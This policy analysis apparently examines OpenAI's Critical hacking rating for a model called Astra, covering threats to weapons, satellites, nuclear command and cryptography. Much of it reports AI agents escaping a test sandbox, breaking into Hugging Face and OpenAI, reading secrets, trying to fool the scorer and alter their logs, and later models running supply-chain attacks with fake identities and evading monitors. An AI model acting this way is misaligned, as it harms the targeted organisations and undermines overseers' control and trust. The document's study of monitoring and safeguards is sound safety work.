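A distant attacker might not be able to do the same, because test teams have permission to work close to the equipment. But the teams mostly used simple methods and had limited time, so GAO thought they had found only a fraction of the flaws. Attackers can guess a password without a Critical model, so a model like Astra would make more difference against weapons whose makers have already corrected such basic mistakes.

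Progress since then has been uneven. GAO's 2020 review called the Pentagon's use of cybersecurity measures "inconsistent" (Doubleday, 2020). A year later, GAO (2021) found that the Pentagon was doing more testing but had awarded some contracts without any cybersecurity requirements. Contractors have to meet only the terms in their contracts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) concludes that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver new technology quickly. Such delays keep older weapons in service longer, and in 2018 GAO thought that a whole generation of them had probably been built without enough attention to security.

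### Satellites and the Viasat attack

Satellites carry military messages, images and navigation signals. An attacker who took control of a satellite could switch it off or move it, but operators can encrypt their commands and monitor how the satellite behaves. Ground equipment is easier to reach, and some of it belongs to companies that serve civilians as well as armed forces.

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. KA-SAT's owner, the American company Viasat, reported that the attackers got in through a badly configured remote-access device. They then reached the part of the network that managed the modems and sent commands to many of them at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. The satellite was undamaged. The United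 States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost remote monitoring, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The military effect is harder to judge. A senior Ukrainian official first described a huge loss of communications but later said the army had used the satellite service only as a backup.

Viasat said the attackers who disrupted its satellite network as Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 had exploited a mistake in a device's settings. A model that finds zero-days might let someone disrupt a network that has no such mistake. But the attack mattered mainly because it coincided with the invasion, and only a state planning an invasion could arrange that timing.

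### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications and procedures that let leaders detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to their forces. Launching a missile is the least likely of the possible cyberattacks on these systems to succeed. A launch normally requires valid codes and action by several people, and some of the equipment is isolated and very old. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in part of its system until 2019.

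An attacker might find it easier to fake a warning or block a genuine order. In a 2018 study for the think tank Chatham House, Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis warned that relying on false information could lead to an inadvertent launch. They also thought a cyberattack when tensions were high could escalate to the use of nuclear weapons.

Even a suspected intrusion could be dangerous. A state that finds hostile software in its command network may be unable to tell whether it is meant for spying or sabotage. In a crisis, its leaders might fear soon losing the ability to retaliate, which would give them a reason to ready their weapons or even use them first. Their rival might see these preparations and ready its own weapons in response.

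In 2020, the nuclear policy researcher James Acton described three ways a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under attack. It could mistake espionage for an attack, malware could spread by accident from conventional systems to nuclear ones, or the state could blame its rival for someone else's operation. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay identified a related danger in 2017. A state that has secretly disabled its rival's weapons may take a harder line in a crisis, while the rival refuses to back down because it still believes its weapons work.

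Leaders may not react so quickly. A training program in 1979 and a faulty chip in 1980 caused US command centres to receive false warnings of a Soviet attack. Officers checked the warnings against other sensors and rejected them. Leaders who know that hackers can fake a warning may also be more willing to wait. But fear of losing their own weapons encourages them to act quickly, so the danger depends partly on how well a country's forces could survive an attack. A government with missile submarines at sea can usually wait longer than one with a few missiles at known sites.

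### Tests on classified networks

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a congressional hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model had needed only hours to break into "almost all" of the government's classified systems. Warner said the information came from General Joshua Rudd, who heads US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency.

NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems* includes a more limited account that an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press. The official confirmed that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and that the model had found flaws within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

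The official's version is more credible than Warner's, because Warner was repeating what someone else had told him and because Mythos Preview's results on Linux show that finding a flaw can be very different from exploiting it. Neither account specifies which systems the agencies tested, how serious the flaws were or what access the model had at the start, and neither mentions weapons. If the agencies ran the model inside a classified network, the test doesn't show whether an outsider could get in.

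There may have been little follow-up with the same model. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* cites a New York Times report that the NSA lost access to Mythos during a dispute between Anthropic and the government. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by August the NSA had a key role in the government's voluntary testing of new models, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

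Frontier models also run inside secret networks. *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*, published by Hindustan Times in July 2025, described their wide use in American intelligence agencies, typically on servers disconnected from the internet. The Pentagon had also awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies to experiment with agents. If a model installed on an isolated network acted outside its instructions, the isolation would limit how far it could spread but not what it could do to that network.

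### The November 2026 cryptography results

Armed forces have to assume that their enemies record their radio and satellite traffic, so they rely on encryption to keep it secret. They also use digital signatures, which let a receiver check who sent an order or a software update and whether anyone altered it. Someone who could break the mathematics behind these protections might be able to read the traffic or forge orders and updates without exploiting a software flaw.

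On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal Claude model had found about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems seem to be hard even for quantum computers, and two US standards for "post-quantum" cryptography rely on that difficulty. One standard, ML-KEM, helps two parties agree on a secret key, and the other, ML-DSA, creates digital signatures (MeriTalk, *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*). One of the papers describes a new quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind both standards.

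The attack does not break either standard. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, estimated in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions. By comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Older attacks need much less computation but are still impractical.

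The attack is an advance because its cost grows more slowly than that of earlier methods as the lattice's structured components get larger. Call the size of each component *n*. As an invented example, suppose that the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and the new one takes 2 to the power of 20 × (log₂ *n*)². The comparison then depends on *n*:

| Component size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
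| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2¹²⁸⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2²⁸⁸⁰ steps |

The new attack does far worse at the smaller size but far better at the larger one. Both standards keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components, so their larger versions come no closer to the sizes at which the new attack does better. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on the mainstream lattice systems.

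CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but it is an open question whether the improvements will reduce the resources needed to break the standards. CIRG still recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the systems now in use with far fewer resources. Britain's NCSC judged that a practical attack would be "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer", according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), remains confident in its standards but wants organisations to adopt them faster.

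### The undisclosed discoveries

Two days after Anthropic published its papers, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

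The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed a new, valid discovery separate from Anthropic's published work. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security", out of criminals' reach. Mint's *AI exposed weaknesses in internet encryption* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had each found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, probably in the older systems that post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace.

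This finding probably matters more to armed forces than the published attack, because it concerns cryptography already in use, but it is impossible to judge how much more without the details. The NSA told operators in its guidance to remove several methods, none of which were approved for the most sensitive US systems. Contractors and allies might still use these methods.

Military organisations have two reasons to adopt quantum-resistant cryptography quickly. An enemy can store encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, when some of the contents may still be damaging. Military equipment also stays in service for a long time. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists weapons equipment and military command among the systems affected, and notes that the component that checks a device's software may be impossible to update after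 purchase. If an enemy could forge the signature on an update, the device might accept malicious software as genuine. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives 1 January as the next deadline under the NSA's rules for national security systems. Those rules already require the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in line with CIRG's advice to use the highest security level each application can support.

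### Whether only states could do it

Individuals and insurgents have also attacked military systems, although some would object that only states have the intelligence, equipment and patience to reach important military targets, and that fear of retaliation restrains them. The attacks on Viasat and the transport contractors fit the first part of this objection, but two other cases do not. US prosecutors accused Gary McKinnon, a British man who said he was looking for evidence of UFOs, of breaking into 97 military and NASA computers in 2001 and 2002. In 2009 American officials confirmed that insurgents in Iraq had intercepted unencrypted video from US drones, reportedly with software that cost $26. Neither McKinnon nor the insurgents took control of a weapon, and both relied on very basic weaknesses.

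Fear of retaliation may also do little to restrain the "unilateral actors" in OpenAI's framework. But a small group with Astra would still lack classified designs, access to isolated networks and copies of the equipment. These obstacles protect weapons and nuclear command much better than they protect contractors and commercial satellite companies. The most plausible way for a small group to cause mass deaths may therefore be the misattribution that Acton described, in which the group breaks into a sensitive network during a crisis and one nuclear power blames another. The group wouldn't need to control a weapon or even intend to start a war. But it would have to reach a network important enough to alarm a government, and the government would have to act before finding out who was responsible.

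### Testing on military targets

There appears to be no published test of Astra, or any other frontier model, against a weapon, a military satellite link or a simulated nuclear command network. The browser and kernel exploits are weak evidence of whether a model could attack such specialised equipment. OpenAI's tests for the rating dealt mainly with software flaws, so they reveal little about whether a model can break the mathematics of encryption.

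The Critical rating therefore does not show that Astra can hack military systems, even though OpenAI names them in its reason for the threshold. Governments are better placed than OpenAI to test models on military targets, and secrecy need not prevent them from publishing the main results. In 2018 GAO reported how quickly testers had taken over a weapon system but did not name the system. An agency could likewise publish how many systems a model attacked, what access it started with and how often it succeeded.

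## Attacks on AI developers' own systems

OpenAI also lists its own infrastructure as a possible target in its rationale for the Critical threshold. More public evidence exists about this target than about weapons or command networks, because OpenAI's models broke into part of that infrastructure in July 2026.

A failure of an AI company's servers would not normally kill anyone, but a thief or a model that controlled them could disable the safeguards against every other risk, including biological weapons. These computers run the filters that block dangerous requests, the monitors that check for misuse, and the controls that can halt a model. In one set of tests for Astra's system card, OpenAI told the model to secretly sabotage a copy of the company's own services. The tasks included disabling monitoring, transferring protected weights and deploying an unapproved version of a model.

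A break-in at an AI developer could raise several risks at once, because the case for releasing a Critical model depends heavily on safeguards that an intruder might disable. The intruder could be an outsider who wants to copy the model, or a model that exceeds its instructions while working inside the company. Disabling the safeguards would not in itself be severe harm. Someone would still have to carry out an attack with the unprotected model, and would face the same obstacles at a power plant or a missile base as before.

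### What a thief would get

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in very large files. A thief who copied the files and had enough suitable computers could run the model privately. The developer would have no way to cut off the thief's access, as it can by closing the account of someone who misuses the model.

A stolen copy of Astra would lack most of its safeguards, because the filters, misuse monitors and customer checks are separate programs on OpenAI's servers. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI also found that the software and standing instructions surrounding a model in a product could cut its tendency to attack systems outside its task more than 100-fold. A thief could run the stolen model without that software and those instructions, and the model might then exceed the thief's instructions too.

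A stolen copy of Astra would still refuse dangerous requests, but the thief could probably remove this behavior with further training. OpenAI used further training to turn Astra into GPT-6 Cyber, which carries out attack tasks that Astra refuses.

The further open-weight models lag behind the frontier, the more an attacker would gain by stealing a frontier model. If the best open-weight models stay four to seven months behind at hacking, the theft would give the attacker a lead of about half a year over anyone who waits for an equivalent open-weight model. The attacker could spend those months exploiting flaws that defenders had not yet found.

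### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, proposed a five-level scale for how well developers protect model weights. Each level describes the attackers that a developer's defences could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Several days, up to $1,000 |
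| SL2 | A capable professional looking for opportunities | Several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts for several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

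RAND thought that no company could yet reach SL5 by itself and that the attempt would need help from national security agencies.

Developers' public statements give only a rough idea of which RAND security level they meet. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard should stop criminal groups and most other attackers without state backing, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. That is close to SL3, but without full protection from insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended controls at about SL2 for a model that reached its critical level for hacking. For Astra, OpenAI describes measures that include encrypting the model's checkpoints (saved copies of its weights) and tightening limits on access. These measures don't translate directly into a RAND level. For example, encryption protects a stored copy from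 a thief without the key, but a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

The large size of the weight files helps defenders somewhat, because the files take time to copy. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. As a hypothetical example, a thief who can send out only one megabyte a second would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes, which gives the security team time to notice.

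Models like GPT-6.2 Astra may make RAND's scale out of date, because it ties an attacker's ability to the size of their team and budget, and a capable model weakens that connection. An attacker with an SL1 budget could pay for five Astra runs on the Zero Energy range at the median cost Help Net Security reports. The range had no human defenders, and such an attacker would first need a model without safeguards. Even so, a company that prepared in 2024 for ten skilled criminals might now have to expect similar skill from one person.

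### What OpenAI's models reached in July 2026

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark, with its usual filters switched off, to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an internal research model that it never meant to release. AI agents running these models got out of the isolated test environment and onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

The attackers ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They went from their first commands on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. OpenAI reports that they also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They changed one of the repositories, but the change never reached a released product.

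Agents also broke into OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on 19 July they gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool OpenAI uses to monitor its own security. OpenAI does not report that the agents interfered with the tool, but an intruder would want such credentials to disable safeguards.

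The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or how its products worked. OpenAI does not say in its report whether any of the secrets could have led the agents to model weights, which is the most important fact for understanding how a model's actions from inside relate to theft. An outsider who took over one of the company's test machines might have started from much the same position as the agents.

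Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in an update to its first announcement that no model planned for release took part, apart from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already released. However, in a separate test on 19 July, another internal model from Astra's family, with different later training, regained administrator access to an internal OpenAI service.

### How long it took to notice

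Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its security staff and their own AI agents stopped the attack, and the company announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had carried it out. It did not yet know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had exposed any OpenAI data.

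On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, later activity inside OpenAI set off the company's own alarm. OpenAI connected this activity to the attack on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might have made the connection themselves.

Responders were also slower than the agents on 19 July. The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, the agents read the 956 secrets at about 14:43, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37.

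OpenAI had seen earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging notes on an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and they decided the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The responders rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI had seen the important signs, but the people in charge of the response had not understood what the communication between agents meant.

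OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write as they work. It calculates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible for the models involved, which wrote openly about trying to deceive the test's scoring software. It is less reassuring about Astra, which has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. In a test where models had to follow rules about how they wrote their reasoning, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time on passages of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

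### Why the agents did it

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents that drew more of them into the scheme. The version of ExploitGym that OpenAI was using had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

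Training had made the problem worse because some exercises rewarded agents for working around missing or broken tools. One agent was supposed to recreate a program it couldn't see, but it found a way to copy the original and received full credit. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one training run for the research model.

Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also studied the incident at OpenAI's request, though only the events of 7 to 13 July. Forlini (2026) summarises their findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the test's answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could hide how they had got the answers.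 OpenAI had first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. OpenAI says that these attempts did not change the logs its monitors use, and that it found little sign of agents trying to fool human reviewers.

These agents tried to mislead the software that checked their work, which a model that was merely looking for answers in the wrong place would have little reason to do. The evidence does not show that they had any aim beyond passing the test, such as taking control of OpenAI.

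### What a High-rated model's part shows about the threshold

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for hacking, below Critical. Sol had a smaller part in the attack than the research model, which did most of the original work, so Sol's involvement may not mean that the Critical threshold is too high. Sol's agents ran commands on a Hugging Face server using a method that another agent had already worked out, and they read small amounts of private data. When one of them tried to get further, the server's permissions stopped it. OpenAI's report gives no rating for the research model, but the company calls Astra its first model to reach Critical.

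As a group, the agents came close to meeting the attack condition of the Critical definition. They found previously unknown flaws and crossed two companies' networks with no person directing them, and OpenAI describes their targets as "hardened production environments". One explanation is that the research model deserved a higher rating than anyone had given it. Another is that hundreds of agents sharing discoveries can do more than a test of one agent would predict. OpenAI has since partly allowed for this by letting Astra use sub-agents in its expert-led trials.

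There is still a real difference in ability between High and Critical models. Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, which Astra solved in every completed run. But a model running inside a developer needs less skill to do harm than an outside attacker does, because it starts with permission to run code on the company's machines and often has working credentials. The Critical threshold describes attacks on hardened targets in general and doesn't account for this access. The July incident shows that a High rating is a poor reason to relax about what a model might do during its own testing, though it fell far short of severe harm and so doesn't prove that OpenAI set the threshold in the wrong place for catastrophes.

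### Similar incidents elsewhere

Other testers had similar trouble within weeks of the July events, which OpenAI called an outlier. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

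In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. This time the agents had not escaped from isolation, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders. OpenAI adds that Sol took its two actions while looking for a way into the simulated network it was supposed to attack.

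Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. To look for other cases, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found none as serious.

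These incidents all involved a hard task, a route to the internet and no filters. All three are ordinary in hacking tests, which makes OpenAI's "outlier" description hard to accept. They are not typical of how customers use the models, however, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a released product would behave this way.

### Astra's simulated attacks

AISI then built a test based on such incidents and ran it on Astra before release. The model had to solve a difficult hacking challenge in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models imitated the internet, so Astra could not reach anything real. AISI wanted to see whether Astra would attempt a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the target will later install.

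GPT-5.5 never carried such an attack through to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created false identities, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and submitted malicious code. AISI notes in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) that some runs reached their budget limit before the later stages, so longer runs might have produced more completed attacks. OpenAI's system card, published about three weeks before AISI's results, gives a lower figure from AISI's tests, 60 of 499 runs (about 12%). The reason for the difference is unclear.

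The system card's figure fell from 60 of 499 runs to two of 500 when AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits. Astra often asked for permission, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval even after recognising that no person had written it.

By contrast, Astra made no attacks in OpenAI's own honeypot test. Both results can be true because an attack would have served a different purpose in each test. OpenAI's honeypots were two services within the test infrastructure, and attacking them was a way to cheat. OpenAI's training penalises cheating, so Astra may have learned to avoid it. In AISI's simulation, an attack could look like a bold way of doing the assigned job, particularly when nobody had defined the job's limits.

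Astra's suspicion that it was in a test could also have affected either result. It often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only because it had concluded that nobody could be hurt, the simulation exaggerates the danger. AISI found some evidence against that explanation when it replayed the July incident with Mythos 5. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. But Mythos 5 is a different company's model, so this does not settle the question for Astra.

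OpenAI accepts that its clean result covers only two planted services and is limited evidence about other tasks. AISI's result matters more to a developer deciding how to contain a model, because containment has to work when the model behaves badly.

### Astra in everyday work at OpenAI

AI models also work on their developers' systems outside hacking tests. OpenAI's staff use Astra to write and run code, so OpenAI replayed 54,218 past internal tasks with Astra in a simulation. Its monitor flagged 34 for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, about half as many as for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, Astra took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read staff messages. In another, it weakened a rule that allowed only reviewed code into production.

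The monitor flagged 34 tasks, or about one in 1,600. At that rate, a company that gave Astra a million such tasks would see about 630 flagged. The monitor classified none of the 34 as part of a wider plan, and most such actions would do little damage. But a developer running a very capable model on many tasks needs a way to catch the few that would do more.

In the secret-sabotage tests, a monitor built for the purpose caught nearly every successful attempt when it had access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice was less reliable at identifying which cases required an immediate alert to the security team. In one run, Astra followed the testers' instructions by sending requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and describing the change as a permitted test. In a separate AISI test with no such instruction, Astra never sabotaged the safety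 research it was helping with.

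## What a Critical rating obliges a developer to do

OpenAI monitors Astra's everyday work partly because its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards inside the company. Once a model is rated High, OpenAI must protect its weights during development and have safeguards ready before release. If the rating is Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

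Once a model is rated Critical for hacking, the framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard". The same rule applies to the other two capabilities it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement.

No Critical standard existed when OpenAI wrote the halt clause in April 2025. The framework's appendix describes only the High standard, which includes giving staff no more access to models than their jobs require, watching for security incidents around the clock and having outside auditors check the controls. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and the clause presumably covers the case in which a model reaches Critical before the update.

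OpenAI has to work out what protection a Critical model needs and provide it before continuing development. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the standard, even if it has not met it, but a separate provision requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development.

### How OpenAI decides that safeguards are good enough

OpenAI gives no figure for "sufficiently minimize". Suppose a model without safeguards would have a 1% chance of causing severe harm each year, and safeguards cut that to 0.1%. Nothing in the framework indicates whether 0.1% is low enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the sections on safeguards for generally not specifying a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

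Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches safeguards to each, presents evidence of how well they work and assesses the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, the panel of OpenAI leaders that also reviews the ratings, can then recommend going ahead, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. The group is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours narrow restrictions over a general halt.

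The advisory group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including how much remaining risk to accept, and can decide without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the board itself can reverse a decision. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would take its review to both the committee and the advisory group.

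These checks are all internal. The advisory group may seek outside opinions but does not have to. When OpenAI announced Astra's rating, it said it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release, but did not report what the advisory group had recommended or whether the board's committee had reviewed the decision.

Accounts also conflict over who prepares the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Both accounts have senior staff in charge of separate subjects, so they differ mainly on whether a single team still exists. The 2023 framework assigned monthly risk reports to a Preparedness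 team, but the 2025 version does not list such a team among its roles. A reorganisation would therefore not break the current rules, though it could make risks that cross subjects harder to notice.

### If a rival takes less care

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, on the reasoning that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

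The last condition is meant to stop developers from competing by weakening their safeguards, but it would still allow OpenAI to weaken its own considerably. As a hypothetical example, if a rival's safeguards blocked half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could drop from blocking 95% to 60% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is the stronger protection, although OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. OpenAI did not invoke this clause when it announced Astra's rating.

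Anthropic similarly argues in its policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused training while less careful ones carried on. It once promised to pause if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it withdrew this promise in February 2026. Anthropic's argument has some force, but every developer can make it, and if they all did, none would pause.

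### What the 2023 version required

The December 2023 version scored each model with and without safeguards, and the score with safeguards determined what OpenAI could do with the model. A Critical score without safeguards therefore did not by itself bar release.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a High model | Allowed, with tighter security | Allowed, with High-standard security |
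| Releasing a High model | Only if safeguards lower its score to Medium | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
| Developing a Critical model | Only if safeguards lower its score to High | Halt until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard; safeguards must also sufficiently minimize the risk |
| Releasing a Critical model | Only if safeguards lower its score to Medium | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |

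OpenAI would score a model with its safeguards in place by repeating the tests it had run without them. A model that could break any software by itself might only speed up a skilled attacker's work once refusals and filters were added. It would then be rated Medium, and OpenAI could release it. In 2025 OpenAI called this method flawed and decided to assess each safeguard separately.

The 2023 rule was more exact about release than the 2025 one, because it required a model to score Medium or below with its safeguards in place. It was also more flexible about development, because it exempted work that made a model safer, while the 2025 halt clause does not.

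OpenAI also promised in 2023 to obtain "dependable evidence" that a Critical model would not start Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. In the framework's hypothetical case, staff forecast that a model will become Critical for hacking within six months, and OpenAI stops training until safeguards are ready. If OpenAI can find a qualified outside auditor, the auditor then confirms that the safeguards work before the model crosses the threshold. The 2025 version requires outside testing of safeguards only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and good testing is available.

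### From the first High rating to Astra's release

OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its next major change of practice came after the July incident, when it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each workload before letting it resume.

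OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The pause lasted two weeks and included some of Astra's training. OpenAI held back certain larger runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer.

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, but let other work continue. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government it planned to delay the release.

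By 18 August, many Astra workloads were still paused, and the largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first and said it would revise the framework. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

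OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after the longest of the announced pauses had ended, and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

### The new safeguards inside the company

OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model. It designed the network controls to stop an agent that breaks out of one workload from reaching the internet or other internal networks. For Astra, it also encrypts the saved weights and limits who can use them.

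A new version of Astra must pass alignment tests, which check whether it stays within its instructions, before staff can use it. OpenAI then gives it to a limited group before making it widely available in the company as a coding agent.

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is rated High. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model is used with tools. The safeguards OpenAI adopted in August therefore cover some models rated below Critical.

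Small detectors monitor the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems that examine the model's reasoning and actions. If these systems find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff at once. Staff are then expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

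This rule could have made a difference on 19 July, when responders began to stop the tests more than five hours after the security tool raised its alert. If that alert had triggered the rule, staff would have had to stop the agents about two hours before they read OpenAI's stored secrets. But the rule helps only if the monitors notice the problem, and in some tests Astra evaded them when OpenAI told it to try.

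OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors, although the figure varies widely between workloads. A developer that skipped monitoring could do more research with the same equipment, which would put developers that keep the promise at a competitive disadvantage.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

OpenAI maintains that it did. In a September policy statement, it promised to slow or stop work on systems it cannot make safe enough, "as we have done before" and as the framework requires. Whether it did depends on what counts as specifying a standard and what counts as a halt.

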